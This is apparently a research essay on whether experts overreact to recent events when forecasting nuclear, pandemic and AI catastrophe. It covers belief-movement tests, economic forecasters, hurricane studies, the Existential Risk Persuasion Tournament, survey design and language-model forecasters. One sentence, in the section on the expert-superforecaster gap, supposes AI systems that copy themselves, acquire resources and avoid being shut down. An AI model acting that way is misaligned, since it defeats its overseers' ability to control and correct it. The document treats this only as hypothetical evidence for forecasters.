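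Downward drift can also make the movement test unreliable if researchers judge how much data they have by the number of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin show this with a politician who will win an election if he gets through every day without a gaffe. With each day he avoids one, a rational forecast of his victory rises slightly towards 100%, and this reduces uncertainty by more than it adds to movement. With enough days, researchers using an ordinary statistical test would almost certainly conclude, wrongly, that the forecaster was irrational. A forecast of nuclear war by a certain date falls towards zero in the same gradual way, so a thousand daily forecasts could produce the same false result. Augenblick and Rabin's minimum of 3 units of movement is meant to prevent this.

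### Rolling windows

Asking each month about the next twelve months removes the downward drift, as asking about "the next ten years" does, but each answer then concerns a different event. The January forecast gives the chance of war between January and December, and the February forecast gives the chance between February and the following January. A rational forecast must equal the average of its future values only if they all concern the same event, so the movement test doesn't apply directly to rolling forecasts.

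A rolling forecast can rise predictably even when the forecaster has made no mistake and received no news. Suppose an expert puts the risk of war at 1% a year but knows that a treaty will lapse in eighteen months, after which she expects a risk of 5% a year. Her twelve-month forecast should stay at 1% for six months, then climb to 5% over the following year as more of the twelve-month window falls after the treaty's end.

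Movement can also build up without limit. If tension between two countries rises and falls so that the true twelve-month risk alternates between 2% and 6%, a forecaster who follows it correctly adds 0.0016 to her movement with each change. After fifty changes her movement totals 0.08, but her uncertainty is back where it began. She would appear to overreact under the movement test, even though each revision matched a real change in the danger.

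Researchers who want both kinds of evidence can ask forecasters each month for the probability of war by each of several fixed dates. They can apply the movement test to the forecasts for a given date once that date has passed or war has broken out. They can also build the rolling series from the same answers, using the risk to the end of December from the January answers, the risk to the end of the following January from the February answers, and so on.

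## Do experts and skilled forecasters overreact to recent events?

Many professional forecasters overreact to news, usually by a modest amount. Company managers and investors also become more cautious after a disaster nearby, and the managers' caution fades within about two years. The most accurate geopolitical forecasters overreact much less. These findings come from inflation, company finances and short-run politics, so they are only indirect evidence that experts on catastrophic risk overreact. They do little to explain why those experts give higher probabilities of catastrophe than superforecasters do.

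### Economic forecasters

Economic forecasts are useful for studying overreaction because the same people forecast the same quantities every quarter and soon learn the outcomes. Bordalo and colleagues used two American surveys, each with about forty forecasters at a time, which together covered 16 variables such as growth, unemployment and interest rates. Some variables appeared in both surveys, giving 20 series of forecasts, the longest running from 1968 to 2014. For each series they estimated b, which measures how a forecaster's revision relates to her later error and is negative when she overreacts.

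For individual forecasters, b was negative in 14 of the 20 series, and in nine of those it was too far from zero to be likely by chance. That number rose to 13 once the researchers allowed for some people being habitually optimistic or pessimistic. For the average forecast, b was mostly positive. The table gives examples from one of the surveys.

| Year-ahead forecast | b for individuals | b for the average forecast |
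|---|---|---|
| Growth of real GDP | −0.23 | 0.45 |
| Growth of consumer spending | −0.34 | 0.18 |
| Interest rate on top-rated corporate bonds | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Inflation | −0.07 | 1.21 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.33 | 0.82 |

Individual forecasters revised their estimates of GDP growth too much. When a forecaster raised her estimate by one percentage point, a rise of 0.77 points would have been right on average. The average forecast moved too little, and should have risen by 1.45 points when it rose by one.

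Overreaction was common, but about a third of forecasters showed no sign of it, and individual forecasters underreacted to news about unemployment and three-month interest rates. Forecasters overreacted less when predicting variables that change slowly, for which today's news contains a lot of information about next year.

In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, Broer and Kohlhas estimated b for inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2020. It was −0.2 for individual forecasters, which indicates overreaction, and 1.1 for the average forecast, which indicates underreaction. But individual revisions explained only about 2% of the variation in forecast errors, so overreaction was a small part of why these forecasts were wrong.

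Broer and Kohlhas also tested which public information forecasters misused. Forecasters gave too much weight to the latest inflation figures, which is recency bias in the strict sense, and to the average forecast from the previous survey. They gave too little weight to changes in the exchange rate and unemployment, which were just as recent. Broer and Kohlhas attribute both errors to overconfidence. They argue that forecasters who think they know more than their rivals give too much weight to their own information and misread public figures that reflect what other people know.

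### When everyone overreacts

The example of five experts and one secret report showed how an average can underreact while one member overreacts, but the average can underreact even if every member overreacts. Suppose each forecaster receives her own estimate of next year's inflation, which is noisy enough that she should move her forecast only halfway towards it. If she exaggerates every revision by 60%, roughly what Bordalo and colleagues estimate for their forecasters, she moves 80% of the way instead. Her b is then −0.375, because she trusts the noisy estimate too much.

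Averaging the forecasts cancels out the noise and leaves only the real news. The average has moved 80% of the way towards the truth when it could have moved all the way, so its b is +0.25. The average will underreact as long as exaggeration doesn't push people's forecasts past their own noisy estimates.

This cancellation won't happen if everyone reacts to the same event. In most quarters, fewer than 80% of the economic forecasters revised in the same direction, but after an invasion or a major outbreak, a panel of experts may all read the same headlines and raise their forecasts. If each of them raises their forecast too much, the average will rise too much as well. So although average economic forecasts respond slowly to news, that is little reassurance about a survey of nuclear experts taken weeks after a famous shock.

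### After a disaster nearby

A hurricane that narrowly misses a company is a cleaner test of overreaction, because it frightens the managers but gives them little new information about their risk. Hurricanes have struck the American mainland about twice a year since 1850, with no trend, and a strike doesn't make another more likely over the next two years. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, compared undamaged firms near a disaster zone with firms farther away. They used cash reserves as a sign of how worried managers were, since companies hold cash partly to survive emergencies.

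After a hurricane, the nearby firms increased their cash by 1.1 percentage points of total assets, or about $15 million on average, relative to the distant ones. The increase built up over a year and disappeared over the next. Managers of nearby firms also became more likely to mention hurricane risk in their regulatory filings. The likelihood peaked at 62% above its usual level and was back to normal two years after the storm.

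As with flood insurance, the reversal came too soon for learning to be a likely explanation. Firms responded only to their first two hurricanes, whereas a temporary rise in cash holdings caused by economic damage spreading from the disaster zone should have recurred with each one. American firms exposed to earthquakes also increased their cash holdings after violent earthquakes in other countries, which could hardly have disrupted the firms' local economies.

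The size of the error is harder to establish. A direct hit cost a firm about $14 million in market value, and nearby firms faced only a 6% chance of one, so their expected loss was less than $1 million. But a prudent firm might still want enough reserves to cover the whole loss. Managers changed their reserves when the risk had not changed, which is better evidence of a mistake. The extra cash also added less to these firms' market value than to that of distant firms, which suggests that investors considered it wasteful.

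Professional investors make a similar mistake. Alok, Kumar and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk* that fund managers based in a disaster region avoided shares of local companies much more than distant managers did. This aversion faded with time and distance from the disaster, and better local information did not explain it. It could cost the funds' investors money, especially after hurricanes and tornadoes.

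*Terrorist Attacks, Analyst Sentiment, and Earnings Forecasts* reports that analysts near a terrorist attack or mass shooting became more pessimistic than the consensus about company earnings, especially if they worked very close to the attack or in a place with little crime. They were also relatively pessimistic around the first and second anniversaries. Availability explains this better than recency, because by then the attack is no longer recent and the anniversary provides no new evidence about a company's profits. However, a forecast below the consensus isn't necessarily less accurate, because the consensus may be too high.

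Some of these reactions may not be changes in belief. *Terrorism activities and long-term annual management forecasts* (2022) concludes that managers use long-term earnings forecasts to offset the pessimism that follows a terrorist attack, which suggests that they publish forecasts partly to influence investors. Fich and Xu (2025), in *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?*, found that mutual funds in areas hit by a hurricane became more likely to support environmental proposals at companies the hurricane had not affected. The fund managers may have come to care more about environmental harm without thinking it more likely.

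### Small and frequent revisions

Skilled geopolitical forecasters behave differently. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues analysed the forecasts of 515 people on 481 questions in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments between 2011 and 2015. They measured update frequency as the number of forecasts a person made on each question, and update size as the average change between successive forecasts. They counted re-entries of the same number separately, as confirmations. For example, a person who says 25%, confirms it, and then moves to 45% and finally 9% has made three forecasts and one confirmation, with an average change of 28 percentage points.

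The researchers measured how often and how much people revised their forecasts on a random half of the questions each person answered, and measured their accuracy on the other half. People who made frequent, small revisions had an average Brier score of 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made rare, large ones (lower is better). The average participant made two forecasts per question and revised by 20 points, while people who had already qualified as superforecasters made about five and revised by 11.

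None of these measures records what news had arrived, so they can't show whether anyone reacted correctly to a particular event. Atanasov and colleagues examined responsiveness further by rescaling every revision and scoring the final forecasts again. Shrinking the revisions by 30% made the scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved the scores by 0.3%. By this measure, the forecasters had slightly underreacted.

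In the belief-movement test, by contrast, the forecasts moved too much on average, in line with the 20% excess that Augenblick and Rabin found. Only people who made small revisions came close to the right amount of movement. Both results can be true because the rescaling exercise measured only each person's final forecast. A forecaster can overreact to weak news along the way and still underreact to decisive news, as people did in the experiments with cards and basketball.

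Forecasters who made small revisions were more accurate mainly because their initial forecasts were better and needed less correction. Frequent revisers did not start with better forecasts, but they improved more while a question was open. The effect of training is consistent with this. The organisers randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of instruction, which included how to find base rates. Those who took it were more accurate and made revisions 12% smaller than the rest, although nobody had told them to make small revisions.

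Telling experts to revise by only a few points after a major shock would therefore be a mistake. If new evidence justifies moving from 5% to 50%, a forecaster who limits herself to an 11-point change would stop at 16%, knowing that she would have to keep raising her forecast even if she learned nothing more.

Small revisions also seem to be a weaker sign of skill when things change. For 73% of the questions, timing mattered and the status quo held, as when a leader stayed in power past a deadline. On the rest, the link between small revisions and accuracy was about a third as strong and could have been due to chance, though fewer forecasters had answered enough of these questions to be included. Atanasov and colleagues think their findings would hold in a more turbulent world, since the tournament covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis, but they accept that the findings may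 not apply where large shifts are common.

### Does the gap between experts and superforecasters show recency bias?

Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggest that dramatic public events were not the main reason experts gave higher probabilities of catastrophe than superforecasters. If they were, we would expect the gap to be widest for dangers that had just been in the news. The tournament began four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, yet the gap was narrowest on nuclear war. It was widest on AI, although ChatGPT had not yet appeared. This pattern doesn't rule out recency bias, because AI experts may have been overreacting to recent technical progress that superforecasters had not followed.

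The gap between two people's forecasts is a poor measure of how they revise them. Suppose a superforecaster starts at 2% and an expert at 4%, and both treat an invasion as evidence with a likelihood ratio of two. They end at 3.9% and 7.7%, so the gap nearly doubles even though they responded identically. If both had overreacted, comparing their forecasts would not reveal it.

Differences in knowledge could justify a gap. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the institute that ran the tournament, says that superforecasters have a record of accuracy in ordinary times, but people at the frontier of a fast-changing technology may notice things that others miss. He gave the example of a question about the cost of the largest AI training run, which the experts forecast at about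 $65 million. In 2024 Karger expected both groups' forecasts to prove too low, and the superforecasters' to be further off.

That kind of knowledge may not settle who is right about catastrophe. The institute found that the participants most worried about AI and those least worried made similar short-run forecasts. Someone can predict training costs well without special insight into whether AI will cause human extinction.

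Selection could produce a gap between experts and superforecasters even if both groups had the same knowledge. People who already fear nuclear war or AI are presumably more likely to make a career of studying it, so experts may have been worried before they entered the field. But Karger suggests that some of the most worried experts stayed out of the tournament because they would rather spend fifty hours reducing the risks than forecasting them, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks too small to be worth their time. If these people were typical of those who declined, the tournament understated the gap.

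Superforecasters' reliance on base rates may explain more of it. Starting from a base rate leads to a very low estimate for an event that has never happened. That habit served them well on questions about elections and wars, but it would mislead them if a new technology had made the historical record irrelevant. They may also revise their forecasts a little too cautiously, since people who made small revisions in the Good Judgment tournaments would have scored slightly better with larger ones.

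A later project by Karger's institute found that recent news doesn't fully explain the disagreement about AI. Of its 22 participants, some put the risk by 2100 at about 25% and others at about 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and hardly converged. They also said how they would revise their forecasts if various events happened by 2030, and the most useful of these questions was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. If the worried group's forecasts mostly reflected excitement about the latest developments, we might expect developments over the next few years to change them more. But people may be bad at predicting what will change their minds.

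Much of their disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave around a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of an outcome such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics also said they would raise their estimate for 2100 from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. That implies a likelihood ratio of about ten, so forecasters who start with a low estimate can still be willing to revise it substantially in response to evidence.

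### From inflation and hurricanes to catastrophes

Economic forecasters overreact even though they find out every quarter how wrong they were. Experts on nuclear war get almost no such feedback, so their errors are likely to last longer, whether they overreact or underreact. We can't infer from the lack of feedback which error is more common.

We also cannot use the estimates of b for economic forecasts to correct a forecast of catastrophe. In Bordalo and colleagues' study, b for individual forecasters ranged from −0.71 for state and local government spending to 0.33 for unemployment, and there is no obvious reason to think nuclear war resembles one more than the other. These estimates also come mostly from ordinary revisions to quantities that forecasters observe regularly, whereas a nuclear crisis may justify the largest revision of an expert's career.

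The hurricane studies are closer in subject, but they differ from forecasts of nuclear war in two ways. Company managers are not experts on hurricanes, while nuclear strategists have spent years studying the danger they forecast. Managers also learn almost nothing from one hurricane about the chance of another, whereas an invasion by a nuclear power is real evidence of danger. Forecasters could therefore be right to become more concerned after the invasion of Ukraine, even if managers in Florida were wrong to do so after a hurricane.

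How experts' estimates change afterwards may be a better clue to whether they overreact. If the estimates return to their old level within two years without a treaty, ceasefire or other good news that reduced the danger, the experts are behaving like the managers. Experts may also be less likely to learn not to overreact, because the managers stopped reacting only by the third hurricane and few experts will live through three serious nuclear crises.

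The tournament evidence is limited in a different way, because half of the Good Judgment questions lasted less than three months and forecasters could learn from hundreds of results. Karger says there is very little research on how accurately anyone forecasts very unlikely events. Superforecasters may be better than experts at judging whether a ceasefire will hold until June, but no better at telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Karger also points out that the true probability of a catastrophe may not lie between the two groups' forecasts.

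## Can survey design separate vivid news from evidence?

Survey design can separate vivid news from evidence by changing how easily respondents recall an event while leaving their evidence the same. The simplest way is to remind a random half of them of an event they all already know about. Neither the XPT nor the 2024 nuclear survey included such a test, so we can't tell from them how much nuclear experts' estimates depend on what is on their minds. Their results do offer indirect clues, because people answered in different formats and for different time horizons.

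### Reminding people at random

Suppose a researcher suspects that the war in Ukraine inflates experts' estimates because it is vivid. She recruits experts who all know about the invasion and Russia's nuclear threats. She asks a random half to write a few sentences about February 2022, and the other half to write about something unrelated to war, such as the last conference they attended. She then asks everyone for the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. Because the split is random, the two halves should be alike on average in knowledge and temperament. If the first half gives clearly higher estimates, the reminder caused the difference.

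The reminder contains no new information, so an expert with settled beliefs would give the same answer after either task. A gap between the two halves' answers therefore means that at least one half is misjudging the risk, but it doesn't show which. The reminded experts may be exaggerating the danger, or the others may have forgotten evidence they should have counted.

A survey prompt describing the exact order Vladimir Putin gave to his nuclear forces might teach some experts something new, so it is safer to ask respondents to write down what they remember. Some respondents will also guess the survey's purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want. A third group could write about the Cuban Missile Crisis instead. If an old crisis raises estimates as much as a recent one, the cause is availability rather than recency. A fourth group could write about an arms control treaty,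 to test whether any mention of nuclear weapons raises estimates.

The main obstacle is recruiting enough experts, because their estimates vary so much. In the 2024 survey, the middle half of estimates ranged from about 1% to 18.5%. With that much spread, a researcher would need about 350 experts to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a reminder that doubled the odds they gave. With the survey's 110 experts, she could reliably detect the effect only if the reminder more than tripled those odds.

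Asking every expert for a forecast some weeks before the main survey would reduce the number of experts needed, because the researcher could compare each person's later answer with their earlier one. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, about 125 experts are enough. Williams and colleagues surveyed the same people twice, a month apart, and 109 experts completed both rounds, so a study of this kind is feasible.

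Finding no effect would be harder to interpret. Someone who works on Ukraine every day already has the war in mind, so a reminder can't make it much more vivid. The war could have been distorting her estimates for months without the experiment detecting it. The experiment would be more informative if it reminded experts of events they know well but rarely think about.

Anniversaries naturally remind people of past events. The closest thing to a test of such reminders on professionals is the finding that company analysts became relatively pessimistic around the anniversaries of nearby attacks. But the analysts were not randomly assigned to work near an attack, and they were forecasting earnings rather than catastrophic risk.

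### How the response format changed the answers

The public survey that accompanied the XPT asked about extinction risk in two ways. Several hundred people first answered in percentages, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. The researchers then went back to the same people, showed them about ten known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

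The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which change mattered more. The examples clearly had some effect. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. He thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may only mean that the risk is very low.

A percentage can express an attitude just as loosely. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%.

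The lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. If an asteroid impact like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, the chance of one by 2100 is roughly 1 in 1.3 million. An estimate of 1 in 15 million for total extinction risk is then too low, even ignoring every other danger, unless humanity has a better than 90% chance of surviving such an impact. Most people probably have no definite belief about probabilities this small, and their answers depend heavily on the question format.

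This instability matters for policy. Morris (2023) reports in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell a risk of 0.001% from one of 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. Researchers can test whether forecasters can tell such risks apart by checking their answers for contradictions or by using simulated worlds where the true probability is known.

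None of this measures recency bias, because no war or outbreak separated the two sets of answers, and the examples changed people's sense of scale, not their memory of recent events. But the result is a reason for caution when comparing forecasts over time. Between the 1997 and 2005 surveys, experts' mean ten-year forecast of nuclear use rose about sixfold, from 5% to 29.2%, far less than the 750,000-fold change the examples produced in the same people's answers. Experts may be steadier, since many had numbers in mind before anyone asked, but by September 2024 the researchers had not repeated the exercise with experts or superforecasters.

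A reminder experiment should therefore use the same format for everyone or also assign formats at random, so that half of the reminded people and half of the others answer in percentages and the rest in odds. If the reminder doubled the estimated odds in both formats, that would be much better evidence of availability than an effect that appeared only with percentages.

### Near-term and long-term risk

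Researchers can look for a crisis effect in past surveys by comparing forecasts over short and long horizons. A temporary crisis should raise the yearly risk over the next few years more than the yearly risk over the century. A forecaster who thinks the world has become permanently more dangerous should raise both.

In the XPT, the median nuclear expert gave a 1% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030, 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100. Williams and colleagues convert these to 0.11%, 0.12% and 0.11% a year. The longer horizons include the years before 2030, so a separate annual rate for each period is clearer. The table calculates these rates from medians published by the Forecasting Research Institute and counts the period to 2030 as nine years, which matches the conversion by Williams and colleagues.

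| Event | Group | To 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity | 13 domain experts | 0.11% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| | 88 superforecasters | 0.056% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
| | 478 members of the public | 0.45% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 13 domain experts | 0.002% | 0.005% | 0.009% |
| | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0013% |

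The experts' rates for a catastrophe are almost flat over time, and their rates for extinction rise. Neither pattern suggests that they thought the war in Ukraine had made the 2020s exceptionally dangerous. If they had started from a usual risk of 0.1% a year and expected ten times that for two years, their forecast for 2030 should have been about 2.7%.

A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. If the war had tripled the risk for two years, the right forecast for 2030 would have been 1.3% instead of 0.9%, and many people would round both to 1%.

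The flat profile is also compatible with recency bias. An expert who overreacts to a war may assume that the present level of danger will last for the rest of the century, which would raise their forecasts for every horizon by about the same factor. Ruling this out would require the same people's forecasts from before the invasion. The layout of the questions may also have encouraged flat answers, since each question listed the three dates together and people could scale up from their first answer. Assigning each respondent one date at random would prevent that.

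Medians can hide what individuals think. Suppose three experts give these forecasts:

| Expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 3.4% | 4% |
| B | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| C | 0.2% | 1% | 8% |

The medians are 1%, 3.4% and 8%, the same as in the XPT. Yet A thinks most of the century's risk falls before 2030, while B and C expect the yearly risk to grow. None of them spreads the risk evenly over time, but one team in the tournament reported "two camps", one that would do so and another that thought the period before the end of 2024 was unusually risky.

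The second camp seems to have had some influence on forecasts of smaller attacks. The XPT also asked for the chance that a single use of a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people. The median superforecaster gave 1.5% by the end of 2024 and 4% by the end of 2030. Counting from the end of October 2022, when participants stopped updating, that is about 0.7% a year up to 2024 and 0.4% a year afterwards. The four nuclear experts who answered gave 2% and 4.5%, or about 0.9% a year followed by 0.4%. Both groups apparently thought the annual risk of a limited attack was highest in the near future. A sensible forecaster might believe this during a war involving a nuclear power, so the higher early rate is evidence of concern about the crisis and not of bias.

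The public's steep profile is less informative than it looks, because people who pay little attention to the horizon give similar answers for 2030 and 2100, which makes the yearly rate appear to fall sharply. The public's median forecast for nuclear extinction was 1% by both 2030 and 2050, which taken literally means there is no risk between those years. To test whether fear of a current crisis explains a steep profile, a researcher would have to compare it with the profile of the same people's forecasts for a danger that has not been in the news.

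### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then, so reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts instead. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two independent groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Prizes increase as the squared difference between the prediction and that median gets smaller. The XPT used this method for its long-run questions.

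The incentive works only if people expect the other group to try hard. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these would win the prize, and nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and believe that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, they can win only by doing it too.

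In an experiment on questions with known answers, forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those rewarded under a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive to be accurate. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but weaker evidence that it removes errors everyone shares.

Suppose the evidence supports a 2% risk of nuclear war, but a month of frightening news has pushed nearly everyone's estimate to 6%. A forecaster who recognizes this and reports 2% misses the other group's median by four percentage points. She would get full marks for reporting 6%, so the scoring rewards her for copying the others' bias.

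Karger and colleagues recognise that people might give forecasts they do not believe because they expect others to be biased. They reply that the problem disappears if participants are known to have strong forecasting records, since assuming that the others are biased is then no longer a winning strategy. That reply is weaker for nuclear war or AI catastrophe, because no one has shown that superforecasters do not share errors about events that have never happened.

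Private information creates a similar difficulty. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who knows an important fact does better to ignore it if the other group is unlikely to know it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups that share information freely. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But their example is an untranslated article, which anybody might find. Fifty outsiders would have had almost no chance of discovering the Kremlin conversations that American intelligence intercepted in 2022, so reciprocal scoring would have discouraged an official who knew about them from using the best evidence available.

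The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the XPT participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. People who understand others' arguments well may be less alarmed. The pattern could also simply reflect where the majority stood. If most people say 1%, a minority say 10%, and everyone assumes that others think roughly as they do, the majority will predict the median better whatever the true risk is. The participants most worried about AI did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts.

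A survey can use the same idea without prizes by asking experts for both their own forecast and their prediction of their colleagues' median. If most experts forecast 2% but predict a median of 6%, they think their colleagues are overreacting, although the 2% forecasts suggest that most aren't.

### Dividing error into bias, information and noise

Only outcomes can show whether a shared forecast is wrong. The BIN model uses outcomes to divide forecasting error into bias, information and noise. It assumes that each question has a hidden score and that the event happens if the score is above a threshold. Forecasters can't see the score but have an impression of it. Bias is how far their impressions are too high or too low on average. Information is how closely the impressions follow the score, and noise is the variation in them that is unrelated to the score.

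The distinction matters because averaging many forecasts reduces only the noise that varies from person to person, while better sources may add information without reducing bias or noise.

Recency bias may appear in the model as noise rather than bias. Suppose forecasters average 15% on questions asked just after a shock and 5% on questions asked in quiet periods, while 10% of the events happen in each case. With equal numbers of each kind of question, the average forecast is 10%, which matches the rate of events. The model would show little bias and would count the swing between 5% and 15% as noise, because it is unrelated to the outcomes.

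A researcher can solve this by fitting the model separately to the two sets of questions. In this example, that would show that forecasts are five points too high after shocks and five points too low in quiet times. But this method needs many resolved questions of each kind, and there has been no nuclear war since 1945 to provide them. Border clashes and regional outbreaks happen often enough to use instead, if we are willing to assume that experts make similar mistakes about larger dangers.

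The same analysis could show whether a reminder makes forecasters more biased, makes them noisier or helps them use what they already know, which a reminder experiment alone leaves open. Researchers could test this by reminding half the forecasters before they answer questions that will resolve within months. If the reminded half made better use of what they knew, the reminder would have corrected neglect.

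### Language models with and without the news

Once an expert has read the headlines, researchers can't observe what she would have forecast without them. But they can run a language model twice on the same question, once with recent articles and once without, and attribute the difference to the articles. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes the usual approach to building AI forecasters as giving a model context and prompting it for a probability, so researchers can easily leave out the news.

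Comparing a model's forecasts with and without a news article shows how strongly the model responds to the article, but not whether it overreacts. If the probability of war rises from 2% to 8% after the model receives an article about troop movements, the implied likelihood ratio is a little over four. That may be too much or too little. One check is to ask the model separately how much more likely such an article would be if war were coming than if it were not. If the answer is "twice as likely", the forecast is inconsistent with the model's own estimate. Another check is to supply five reports of the same event. Four of them add almost no evidence, so the forecast should be nearly the same as with one report.

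The date of the event determines what this kind of experiment tests. A model trained on text from 2025 already has a lot of information about the 2022 invasion, so an article about it is mostly a reminder. An article about something that happened after training is new evidence. If both kinds of article move the forecast by similar amounts, the model is probably responding to whatever it was just shown, whether or not the information is new. Researchers also have to choose questions that were still unresolved when the model was trained, or the model may reproduce the known outcome.

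Instructions can also have a large influence on forecasts. One prompt in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes the model as a superforecaster and tells it to look for comparable past events and start from their base rate. These instructions may lead the model to give little weight to news, and nuclear experts answering a survey don't receive them. A fair comparison would include model runs without the instruction to use base rates, or give the experts the same instruction.

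If a language model overweights vivid news, it might have learned to do so from human writing, but that wouldn't show that nuclear strategists do the same. Models are more useful for preparing an experiment on people. Researchers could try hundreds of reminders of vivid news on a model that already has the relevant facts, and discard any that seem to add evidence, before surveying a few hundred busy experts.

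## What new information has arrived about nuclear, biological and AI risk?

Events since 2020 justify raising forecasts of nuclear war and AI catastrophe, though not dramatically. Covid-19 gave many forecasters a reason to expect more pandemics of similar size, but little reason to expect one that kills a tenth of humanity.

### Nuclear war

The war in Ukraine remains the world's deadliest conflict. Researchers at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted at least 94,700 deaths there in 2025, about 62% of all battle-related deaths (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). They also counted eight conflicts between states that year, up from two in 2023 and the most since their records begin in 1946. The total number of conflicts involving at least one state has risen much less, from 59 in 2023 to 61 in 2024 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2025) and 65 in 2025. Only thirteen of those 65 caused 1,000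 or more battle-related deaths that year.

Nuclear risk depends more on who is fighting than on how many conflicts there are. Uppsala University names four interstate conflicts: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Syria. Each involves a nuclear-armed state, and India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons. Hellman estimated nuclear risk by multiplying the rate of dangerous crises by the chance that a crisis turns nuclear. On that method, these conflicts are a good reason to raise the estimated rate of crises, but every conflict that ends without nuclear use is also a small reason to lower the estimated chance that a crisis turns nuclear.

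The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is evidence of both danger and restraint. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, and that both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. These events should make forecasters more worried if they had assumed that nuclear-armed states would never attack such bases, and less worried if they had assumed that any such attack would lead to nuclear war.

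Experts disagree about how crises escalate, so they can draw different conclusions from the same facts about recent conflicts. In 2024 Kwong and colleagues held three workshops at which 36 nuclear specialists, forecasters and other experts considered imaginary crises set in 2029. Each crisis had already killed 25 people, and participants estimated the chance of each further step towards nuclear war. Their estimates varied enormously, and they disagreed about the most likely routes to escalation and how much escalation would depend on the way a crisis began.

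SIPRI estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that those stockpiles grew by only about 130 warheads, or 1.4%, over the previous year. Part of the increase came from Kristensen and Korda's reassessment of Russia's forces based on new information. China added about 20 warheads, for a total of about 620. The world total is still falling, but only because America and Russia are dismantling old warheads, and new ones may soon enter stockpiles faster than old ones are dismantled.

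Another 130 warheads make little difference to the probability of a catastrophe when states have already deployed about 4,000. The kind of weapon may matter more. Russia has fired its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine with conventional warheads, but the missile can also carry nuclear ones, so a country that detects a launch may not know which kind is coming. But the large increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear warheads that America predicted in 2020 has not happened.

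New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Its expiry date had been known for years, so experts who never expected a successor should already have included the treaty's end in their forecasts. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, so anyone who had followed the previous two had little reason to be surprised.

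The end of New START will also make future forecasts harder to judge. Kristensen and Korda point out that it removed a source of official data on how many long-range weapons America and Russia had deployed. Without that data, researchers will find it harder to tell a real increase from a correction to an earlier estimate.

Worsening communication between governments may be more concerning than the number of warheads. SIPRI describes a loss of diplomatic channels for managing crises and a lack of direct communication between some nuclear-armed states. The 2024 survey also asked nuclear experts and superforecasters which policies would reduce the risk of a large nuclear war. Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* reports that a multilateral system for communicating in a crisis emerged as the most promising, ahead of widely discussed ideas such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons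 first.

Despite all this, no state has used a nuclear weapon. In the simple counting model, four more years without nuclear use lower the estimated yearly risk only from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.63% at the end of 2025. Such years are more informative when they occur during a dangerous war. The table shows the chance of no nuclear use in the first four and a half years of the war in Ukraine, for three possible yearly risks.

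| Yearly risk of nuclear use during the war | Chance of no use in 4.5 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 20% | 37% |

The absence of nuclear use should raise the odds of a 1% yearly risk 2.6-fold relative to a 20% risk, but only 1.2-fold relative to a 5% risk. It is decent evidence against the highest estimates of the war's nuclear risk, but it barely helps to choose between the moderate ones.

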